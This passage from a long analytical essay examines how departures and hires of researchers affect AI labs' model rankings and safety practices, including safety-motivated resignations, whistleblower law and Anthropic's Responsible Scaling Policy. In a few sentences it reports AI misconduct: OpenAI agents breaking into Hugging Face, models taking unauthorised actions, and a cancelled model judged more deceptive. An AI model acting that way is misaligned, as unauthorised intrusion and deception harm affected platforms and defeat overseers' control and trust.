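- September: Mira Murati, chief technology officer, resigns on the same day as Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph.

After Schulman left, and with Brockman away, only two of the 11 founders, Sam Altman and Wojciech Zaremba, were still at work. Brockman has since returned and is president again.

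If losing leaders seriously damages a lab, that should have been visible at OpenAI between early 2025 and spring 2026. OpenAI lost first place to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for a while in November 2025, but GPT-5.2 took it back and was first when Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index at the start of 2026. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 was one of the three models ahead of Muse Spark.

OpenAI's later models have done about as well, staying at or near the top of the rankings even though Meta also hired many of the company's researchers in 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol was second in July, one point behind Claude Fable 5. In September, GPT-6 Astra tied Fable 5.1 for first place at about 40% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came second in November.

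OpenAI grew its staff about sixfold between late 2023 and March 2026 and bought far more compute. It also promoted successors who knew the work, such as Jakub Pachocki, who had led research there for years before he replaced Sutskever as chief scientist. A smaller lab, or one with nobody ready to take over, might have struggled more after the same departures.

OpenAI once held the lead alone and now shares it. The departures in 2024 don't explain that change very well. Anthropic's models were already strong when Schulman joined, and he stayed only about six months before moving to Thinking Machines Lab. The much earlier departure of Anthropic's founders probably hurt OpenAI most, though their company took several years to become OpenAI's equal.

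Anyone who looked only at the next eighteen months would have missed that. The founders who left in 2024 may do the same, but Thinking Machines is well short of it so far. Its Inkling 2 Small scored 31 in November, less than half of Fable 5.2's score.

### xAI and Apple

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders. By February 2026 at least half of the twelve founders had left, including Igor Babuschkin, Christian Szegedy, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, took over xAI that month.

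xAI's models improved afterwards. In April its Grok 4.20 ranked below Muse Spark. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Grok 4.5 scored 54 in July, six points behind the leader, and Grok 4.6 scored 61 on 1 September, level with OpenAI's best model and five points behind Anthropic's. OpenAI moved ahead again eight days later with GPT-6 Astra, and Google took first place in late October with Gemini 4 Carbon. That probably left xAI fourth or lower in the autumn, which is not obviously worse than its position when its founders were still there.

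xAI most likely kept up because of its compute. It built so much that it now sells around $26 billion worth a year to Anthropic and Google, according to Kan and colleagues. These sales could also mean that xAI is short of promising ideas, perhaps because it has lost most of its founders. A lab with plenty of ideas would presumably keep more of its chips for itself. xAI has not said how it divides its compute, so this is speculation.

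Apple's models were behind before Pang, who was in charge of them, left for Meta in July 2025. Apple had postponed its improved Siri assistant that March, and being behind may have made him easier to recruit. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would build on Gemini.

Meta offered Pang more than Apple paid any of its top leaders except the chief executive. Matching the offer would have meant paying the head of one engineering group more than the people he worked under, a problem AI labs mostly don't have. Apple makes most of its money from phones, so it had good reason to refuse and then to license a model from someone else.

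### Chinese labs

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with a team it had mostly trained itself. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that nobody who worked on its V2 model had come back from overseas. He preferred recent graduates of Chinese universities.

That approach has since made DeepSeek a target for other companies' recruiters. Luo Fuli, who worked on V2, joined the phone maker Xiaomi in November 2025 to lead its MiMo models, and by September 2026 she had reached the highest rank in Xiaomi's system, according to VietTimes. Guo Daya, whom Tencent and Alibaba had also approached, went to ByteDance in April 2026 to lead a team working on agents. After Luo left, DeepSeek V4 Pro still beat Muse Spark on most benchmarks that spring, and V4.1 models followed in the autumn. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 30 in November at a cost of 26 cents a task, which is far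 behind the leading models but respectable for a company that wasn't in this field two years earlier.

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, has come closer. In July its Kimi K3 was third on the index at 57, three points behind the leader and a point ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. By November Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46 on the revised version, two more than Muse Wonder. So a company that never made offers like Meta's had a model about as good as one of Meta's best. Kan and colleagues argue that Chinese labs have too little compute to reach the frontier, and they may be right, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was 19 points behind Fable 5.2. Chinese labs can also learn from rivals without hiring anyone, by training on a stronger model's answers, and American labs have accused them of doing this.

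ByteDance and Tencent hired leaders from American labs. Wu Yonghui had been at Google since 2008 and was a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, where he worked on Gemini. He joined ByteDance in February 2025 to run Seed, its model research division, and changed how the division divides resources between current models and long-term projects. Seed then lost several people to Tencent, including the former head of a computer-vision group and an infrastructure specialist.

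Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent at 27. He began as chief AI scientist, then took over the language models, and in July 2026 Tencent merged its language and multimodal teams under him. Tian Yonglong, who had worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, joined in mid-2026 to lead the multimodal research. Pang Tianyu, who came from a Singapore lab, reportedly left Tencent after less than nine months.

Tencent's Hy4 scored 35 in November, well below Moonshot's and Alibaba's best. Yao had been there less than a year, and a new leader's first model usually depends on decisions someone else made, so it is early to judge him. But the scores so far are not evidence that a senior recruit from an American lab quickly puts a Chinese company ahead of its domestic rivals.

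### Departures from Anthropic

Anthropic has gained more from these moves than any other lab, but it has also lost people. Two of its engineers reportedly joined Meta in 2025. In the autumn of 2026, three of the best-known people behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, left within ten days of each other.

According to Infobae's *Cat Wu, jefa de producto de Claude Code, dejó Anthropic* (2026), the engineer Thariq Shihipar and Anthony Morris, who created Claude Code's desktop version, said goodbye to Anthropic on 24 October. Shihipar wanted a break before starting something new. Catherine Wu, Claude Code's head of product, left on 30 October. On 4 November she announced that she was joining OpenAI to lead product management for its core products, including Codex, which competes directly with Claude Code.

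Wu said she respected OpenAI for showing that scaling up models works and for reaching more than a billion people. People had speculated that leaving Anthropic might let her sell her shares sooner, but according to Mint's *Who is Cat Wu?*, she said this played no part in her decision. Her account is plausible because the first sales windows after Anthropic's listing treat current and former staff alike. She had joined in the summer of 2024, so on a standard four-year vesting schedule she would have given up a little under half of her original grant by leaving, less than three weeks before the company went public. She had also left in 2025, when she and Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, joined the coding start-up Cursor and returned shortly afterwards.

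The effect of losing Wu is not yet known. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 within a week of her announcement, but the model was already finished by then. Index scores are also the wrong measure, because Wu was a product manager and did not train models. She knows how customers use a coding agent, what they complain about and probably what Anthropic planned to release next. Claude Code had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue by February 2026, and OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic in sales to businesses earlier in the year. If her move matters, the effect should appear in Codex's share of the business market during 2027.

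### Comparing the cases

| Lab | Who moved, and when | What the lab released afterwards | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, losing people | 11 of 14 Llama authors, 2023 to May 2025 | Leading open models in 2024, then the weak Llama 4 | Hundreds of new staff on later models |
| Meta, buying people | Wang and at least 14 researchers, June 2025, more later | Muse Spark, 4th in April 2026; Muse Wonder Full, 15 points behind in November | Management, compute, training data |
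| OpenAI | Chief scientist, chief technology officer and others, 2024 | Models at or near the top in 2025 and 2026 | Sixfold growth in staff, more compute |
| xAI | At least half of 12 founders by February 2026 | Grok 4.6, five points behind the leader in September | SpaceX took over; very large compute |
| Apple | Pang, July 2025 | Turned to Google's Gemini in January 2026 | Siri was already late |
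| DeepSeek | Luo, November 2025; Guo, April 2026 | V4 Pro, ahead of Muse Spark on most benchmarks | Rivals offered much higher pay |
| Tencent | Yao, December 2025; Tian, mid-2026 | Hy4, at 35 in November | Merged its model teams |
| Anthropic | Wu and two colleagues, October 2026 | Too early | Listed on the stock exchange |

A few cases rule out some strong claims. OpenAI and xAI both stayed competitive after losing most of their founders, so that doesn't necessarily ruin a lab within eighteen months if it has money, compute and capable deputies. Moonshot came close to the leading labs without buying famous researchers. Meta's case shows that a rich company can go from a failed model to a competitive one in under a year, though Meta had not reached first place after seventeen months.

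The cases are all famous, so they can't show how large the usual effect of a departure is. Accounts tend to leave out labs that lost someone important and did fine, and labs that hired expensively and gained nothing.

Departures are also so common that one will nearly always precede a bad model. If a lab has an even chance of losing somebody prominent in any given quarter, the chance of at least one such loss in the year before a release is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, whether the release goes well or badly. A departure before a failure is therefore almost no evidence that the departure caused it.

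A fairer test would list every senior departure from every lab before the next models' scores were known, then compare the models released after departures with those released after periods with fewer departures. Even that study would probably detect only large effects, because there are perhaps ten labs with a few major releases a year each, and the benchmarks keep changing.

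## When people leave over safety

Some of the people who left OpenAI in 2024 had objected to how it handled risk, and their absence may have changed the company in ways benchmark scores don't measure. Since then, other staff have left Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind over safety or ethics and said so publicly.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman studied what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or object and try to improve it, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. When a state school declines, the parents who mind most may move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people who would have complained most effectively.

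Suppose 20 of the 100 researchers at a lab would strongly object to a rushed release. In an ordinary year, eight people leave at random, the lab replaces them with similar people, and it still has about 20 objectors. If the eight who leave are all objectors, 12 remain, and the eight recruits include one or two more. The number of objectors has fallen by about a third, although turnover was no higher than usual.

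Exit can also force change if the person leaving is hard to replace, or if the departure alarms customers, regulators or other staff. The possibility of exit helps voice too, since managers listen more carefully to someone who might resign. Hirschman thought loyalty was useful because it keeps people inside long enough to try objecting first.

A researcher who leaves a lab for fear of what it might build is still exposed to the danger, unlike a customer who stops buying a bad car. Hirschman argued that people in this position choose between objecting from inside the organization and objecting from outside it. Most of the people who have left AI labs over safety kept objecting after they left.

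### OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned on 14 May 2024. Sutskever did not cite safety as a reason. Leike wrote three days later that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. By the end of the month he had joined Anthropic.

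Fortune soon reported, citing around half a dozen sources, that OpenAI had never given the team its promised share of compute and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The promise covered only 20% of the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023, which would be a smaller share of the total as the company added more. If a lab's compute triples in a year, 20% of the original amount is less than 7% of the new total.

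The best-known estimate of how many safety staff left comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly. He told Fortune in August that about 30 people had been working on the long-term risks of very capable AI, and that about 16 remained. At OpenAI's general exit rate of about 18% a year, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year, but this one lost about 14 in several months. Kokotajlo was a critic estimating the size of a group with no official boundaries, but the rate was unusual even if he was wrong by several people.

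Not all of the researchers left in protest. John Schulman took over OpenAI's alignment work after Leike left, then moved to Anthropic in August to focus on it. He said OpenAI's leaders had supported the work.

### February 2026

Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic. According to Financial Express (2026), he resigned in February 2026 with a public letter in which he wrote that the "world is in peril", and he planned to write and study poetry. He also wrote about how hard it is for people and organisations to act on their values under pressure, but he did not accuse Anthropic of any particular decision, so other people's accounts of why he left are mostly guesses.

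Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, gave much more specific reasons when she resigned the same week in a New York Times essay, just as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and she feared that a business built on advertising would eventually use this information to manipulate them. OpenAI said that advertisements would not influence the chatbot's answers. Her objection concerned privacy and business incentives, while Leike's team had worried about loss of control, though headlines described both as "safety" concerns.

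### Google's deal with the Pentagon

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that pledge from its principles in February 2025.

A year later the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI and xAI accepted similar terms.

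Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, spent about two months trying to stop Google from accepting them too. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) writes that he expected Google to tolerate the resignation of a hundred engineers but not the loss of one star. He concentrated on Jeff Dean, then the company's chief scientist, who had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. He focused on one person because he thought Google could break up a group of senior objectors with retention bonuses. He was trying to use the threat of a resignation to give internal objections more force.

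About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to act. In March Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case. The New York Times reported that signatures from Google staff worried some Pentagon officials, who feared Google might back out again, as it had in 2018. Turner had also written a 25-page proposal for the contract. It called for a seven-member review body and a yearly report telling AI staff which of the body's decisions had been overruled. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told Turner to have two senior policy people evaluate the proposal, but Turner says they never did.

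On Monday 27 April more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. They argued that Google could not monitor its models on networks cut off from the internet, so trust would be the only safeguard. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter came too late to be a fair test of staff influence, so Turner's campaign, which started in February, is a better one.

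Google's contract with the Pentagon allows "any lawful purpose" but states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. He thought OpenAI's contract gave more protection against surveillance, but noted that OpenAI had published less of its text. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

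The letter eventually gathered about 1,000 names, but Google did not change course. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened staff since 2018, and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Google could also point to competitors that had signed, and to what had happened to Anthropic.

OpenAI conceded more over its own Pentagon deal. Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the deal in early March, but her exit can't have prompted the apology, which came a few days earlier. Staff had been objecting and customers had been boycotting ChatGPT, and losing customers probably alarmed OpenAI more than a petition would have.

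Four people are known by name to have left Google mainly over its military work.

| Person | Job at Google | Left | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | Safety researcher, DeepMind | June 2026 | The Pentagon deal had no binding limits on weapons or mass surveillance |
| René Mayrhofer | Director, Android platform security | Announced in June, with notice until August | Pacifism, the "any lawful purpose" terms, and abandoned climate goals |
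| Andreas Kirsch | Research scientist, DeepMind | October 2026 | Oversight too weak for military and classified use |
| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer, DeepMind | October 2026 | Contracts with the American and Israeli militaries |

Turner declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his essay. Mayrhofer wrote that he would not work for armed forces engaged in offensive warfare (Business Today, *Management has lost its moral compass*, 2026). Liguori had worked on routing electricity more efficiently. She used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced its Pentagon deal, and resigned about six months later (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026).

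Four public resignations are few compared with about 1,000 signatures. At an ordinary exit rate of 10% a year, a group that size would lose around 50 people in six months, and some signatories may have left quietly for the same reason. When Dean left in August, Turner praised him for honouring his pledge but acknowledged that no public information connects his departure to the deal.

Other staff have sought a formal say. In May, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, though DeepMind staff as a whole did not vote (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026). The union members want Google to restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Google rejected voluntary recognition but offered talks through a state-backed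 conciliation service, according to Reuters (*Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026).

After the talks failed, the union and Unite asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee on 12 November to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official said that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that by 1 December organisers expected a vote soon among about 1,200 London staff. If the unions win, Google will have to negotiate with them, but it can still refuse to change its military contracts.

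### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician who worked on pre-training, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry, writing that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but believed they needed to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

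Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety efforts were genuine, but that no company could responsibly build AI beyond human ability without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Anthropic did not immediately comment.

Coxon's departure from Anthropic prompted two senior safety researchers who stayed to speak more openly under their own names, at least for a few days, whereas Hirschman's mechanism would lead us to expect less objection after an exit. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, though he considered the risk from present models low. Samuel Marks wrote that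 companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). More than 1,300 staff at frontier labs had already signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow AI development.

David Robinson worked closer to release decisions at OpenAI. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 major model launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI judges whether a model is too risky to release. He resigned after three and a half years and published his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. He wrote that OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026),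 and that those failures were growing as models became more capable.

Robinson pointed to an incident in July in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wanted labs to work more like nuclear power plants, with slower planning and several layers of protection. He disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm and said the decision to speak was his own. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. The company said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring.

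OpenAI lost other safety staff around the same time. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, had already left, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's exit. Dismissal removes people who might object, as exit does, though it is neither exit nor voice in Hirschman's sense.

### What the labs did next

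The table covers up to six months after each departure. For the autumn cases that period runs into 2027, so those rows are incomplete.

| Departure | What the lab did | Already under way? | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike and others, OpenAI, May 2024 | Closed the superalignment team in May and its AGI readiness team in October; formed a board safety committee | The first closure followed its leaders' exits | The committee's membership, but not its deliberations |
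| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise to stop training if safeguards fell short | Almost certainly, since the new text came out two weeks later | Both versions of the policy |
| Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Went ahead with advertising | Yes | The advertisements, but not how OpenAI uses the data behind them |
| Turner and Mayrhofer, Google, June 2026 | Kept the Pentagon contract | Signed before either left | Very little, since the full contract is not public |
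| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Released Claude Fable 5.2 in November | Yes | The model and Anthropic's published tests |
| Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Promised more outside evaluation and monitoring; released GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Partly | The model and its safety report |

Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credits Liguori with helping to force Google to reverse its policy of gagging former staff, the company's one visible concession.

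Two welcome changes came before the departures that might seem to have caused them. When Coxon posted, OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken steps to pause some training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, days before Robinson's essay. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive.

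The cancellation is the best evidence that a lab's remaining safety staff can still stop a release after others have left. It is hard to say how much credit they deserve, because the Hugging Face break-in had made any further accident very damaging for OpenAI. Outsiders knew that the model never came out, but they could not see the test results or tell whether OpenAI would have made the same decision a year earlier.

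Anthropic's policy rewrite, by contrast, loosened an earlier promise to stop training more capable models unless its safeguards were ready. The company argued that stopping on its own would not help if rivals carried on, reasoning that Coxon later criticised. Sharma's exit didn't prevent the change, and nothing in his letter suggests he left because of it. The example shows that a lab with many committed safety staff may still loosen its written commitments.

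Compute and testing time are the hardest to track. No frontier lab regularly publishes how much compute its safety researchers get, so outsiders still cannot check Leike's main factual complaint. Newspapers have occasionally reported on testing time, as in April 2025, when the Financial Times wrote that some of OpenAI's testers had days for work that had once taken months. That report came eleven months after Leike resigned, and faster competition could explain the shorter testing time as well as the loss of safety staff could.

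In May 2024, OpenAI withdrew its restrictions on former staff within days of coming under pressure from a news report as well as from the departures. Outsiders could confirm the change.

### What former staff may say

Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on 17 May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused, or who signed and later criticised the company, risked losing all their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

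Altman apologised the next day and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within a week the company told former employees that it would not do so and released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the terms bound both sides. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and released the people concerned in July 2024 after critics raised the matter.

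In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many AI risks break no law. They asked companies for four things:

- no agreements that bar criticism over risk, and no retaliation for it
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
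- a culture in which staff may discuss risks openly while protecting trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who go public after other routes have failed

Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI. All four who were still there signed anonymously.

California adopted part of this in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law protects staff who assess or manage serious safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power to act, and may not use contracts to prevent such reports. The report must concern a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which broadly means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people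 or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates.

SB 53 would have helped few of the people who left in 2026. The law probably covered Robinson's job, but it doesn't protect magazine essays. Coxon trained models, so he may not have been in a protected role. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which rules out most complaints about the Pentagon's use of Gemini.

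DeepMind's London staff come under British law instead. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, for instance about a crime or a danger to health and safety. It sets stricter conditions for going to the press, and an ethical objection to a lawful contract may not qualify for protection. According to Paul's *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (2026), Kirsch wrote that staff were afraid to discuss AI safety and warfare because their contracts bar public criticism. Google replied that it has dedicated channels for concerns and strict rules against retaliation. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reported that Liguori spoke to the BBC despite the restrictions in her contract.

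The main federal proposal in the United States is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who report AI security weaknesses, or a company's failure to deal with a substantial danger, even if the company had broken no law. Anyone a company punished for reporting could complain to the Labor Department and then sue for reinstatement and double back pay. No employment contract could waive these rights. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber. Like SB 53, it would protect reports to officials and managers, so it would do little for people who want to warn the public directly.

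## Whether safety practice travels with people

Some people who leave a lab over safety join a rival, as Jan Leike did within weeks of resigning from OpenAI. Moves like his could change safety practice in three ways. New arrivals may bring methods and expectations from their old lab. Labs may adopt safety policies because the researchers they want to hire care about them, which is part of what Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Safety staff may also gather in one lab, leaving the others with too few people to argue for caution.

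### Founders who came from OpenAI

Anthropic's founding is the best-known case of people taking their views on safety to a new company. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025). He left in 2020 with his sister Daniela and several other researchers, partly because they worried that OpenAI was putting commercial success ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). They founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023).

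Founders can bring a practice with them more easily than employees can, because nobody at the new company can overrule them. In 2022 Anthropic chose not to release a working version of Claude. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that many people concerned with AI safety took this as a sign that the company put safety before money and acclaim. Amodei had seen OpenAI hold back the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019, so he may have brought the idea with him.

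The founders also knew how to train a model on human judgements of its answers, a method that Amodei, Leike and Paul Christiano had helped develop in 2017. But the three had published it, so Google and Meta could use it without hiring any of them.

The founders of xAI and Mistral also came from leading labs, including DeepMind and Meta. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine companies, gave both spin-outs a failing grade in July. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, while xAI scored 0.65 and Mistral 0.33. Founders' previous employers therefore seem to matter less than what the founders wanted when they left.

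### Safety staff who changed labs

Leike joined Anthropic, which already did a lot of safety research. He said he would continue OpenAI's superalignment work there, including the attempt to have AI models do part of the safety research themselves. OpenAI kept working on this too, and lists a group called "Automating Alignment" among its safety teams in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey. Both labs now pursue the idea, though Anthropic might well have taken it up without Leike. John Schulman, who followed him from OpenAI to Anthropic to work on alignment, stayed only about six months.

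Outlook Business reported in June 2026 that Arthur Conmy had moved from Google to Anthropic. Anthropic gained a safety researcher, and Google may have lost a model builder. Half a year is too short for one engineer's influence to appear in a lab's publications.

People have also moved in the other direction. Early in 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, as its head of preparedness, who runs testing of models for severe dangers. Sam Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. OpenAI had moved an earlier holder of the post, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning in 2024, and in December 2025 it was advertising the job at a salary of about $550,000.

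One way to look for such a person's influence is to see whether the new lab adopts a practice that only the old lab has. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety policies of 12 companies. Only Anthropic described in detail a post like a bank's chief risk officer, a senior person responsible for seeing that the company follows its own policy. If Scandinaro had brought this approach to OpenAI, its safety staff might have gained more authority over releases. In July the Future of Life Institute was still asking OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling its Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews dangerous capabilities. But the institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, when Scandinaro had been at OpenAI only a few months.

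The same test can be applied to Meta, which drew 21% of DeepMind's recent leavers, according to the Zeki figures in Fortune (2026). DeepMind was the only one of the 12 companies whose policy covered all four dangers Stelling and colleagues looked for, including harmful manipulation of people. Meta's policy covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies in December 2025. By summer 2026, Meta was running more safety tests but still left out manipulation.

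That is not very surprising, because Zeki counted researchers and engineers of every kind, and most of those who went to Meta presumably build models. Hiring a rival's researchers doesn't bring in the rival's safety practice if few of them worked on safety.

### One policy, from an idea to a lab

A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has the best-documented history of any safety practice at the labs. The main account is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

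- 2023: Karnofsky works with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, to develop the idea and pitch it.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first such policy.
- 2024: About a year later, Karnofsky begins to spend much of his time advising Anthropic on it.
- January 2025: He joins Anthropic full-time, with the policy as his main job.
- February 2026: Anthropic releases version 3.0, which he led.

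Anthropic adopted the policy more than a year before Karnofsky joined. The idea came in writing from METR, an outside organisation whose founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. METR began inside a research centre that Christiano set up after leaving OpenAI. People who left the labs for a non-profit may therefore have spread this practice further than anyone who moved to a rival lab. Christiano has since returned to OpenAI in a supervisory role, on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practice across the company.

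Anthropic's original policy made "if-then" commitments. If a model could do something dangerous, such as give real help to a person trying to make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards. Otherwise, it had to stop training or releasing more capable models until those safeguards were in place.

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Karnofsky believes that without the policy Anthropic would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the live product and keep updating them. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided on exemptions, and worked with Claude's resellers so that they ran the same checks.

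Karnofsky helped run the work he is judging, and he is unsure whether it was worth the effort. Still, his description helps explain why one recruit can seldom bring a practice like this to another lab. A safety researcher can describe the classifiers on the first day, but they won't work well unless many departments with other priorities cooperate.

Karnofsky's arrival did change Anthropic's practice, in a direction many safety advocates disliked. He writes that he pushed for the new version of its safety policy for about a year and takes "significant responsibility" for it. Anthropic has dropped the promise to pause, and it now separates the measures it will take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

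Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. For example, protecting its models from theft by state hackers is now a recommendation for the industry instead of a promise. Karnofsky defends this change by arguing that Anthropic could not build such protection within about two years without a pause that might last much longer. He also doubts that a pause by one company would persuade the others, because tests can show that a model might be dangerous long before they can show that it is. He thinks it would currently be more likely to do harm than good, though he accepts that pausing alone to sound the alarm could one day be the best option.

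Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it because they doubted Anthropic would ever have kept the promise. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers asked Anthropic to restore the promise. The change is the clearest case of one person's move altering what a lab promises. It may not be typical, because Karnofsky had helped invent the policy and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

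### The race to the top

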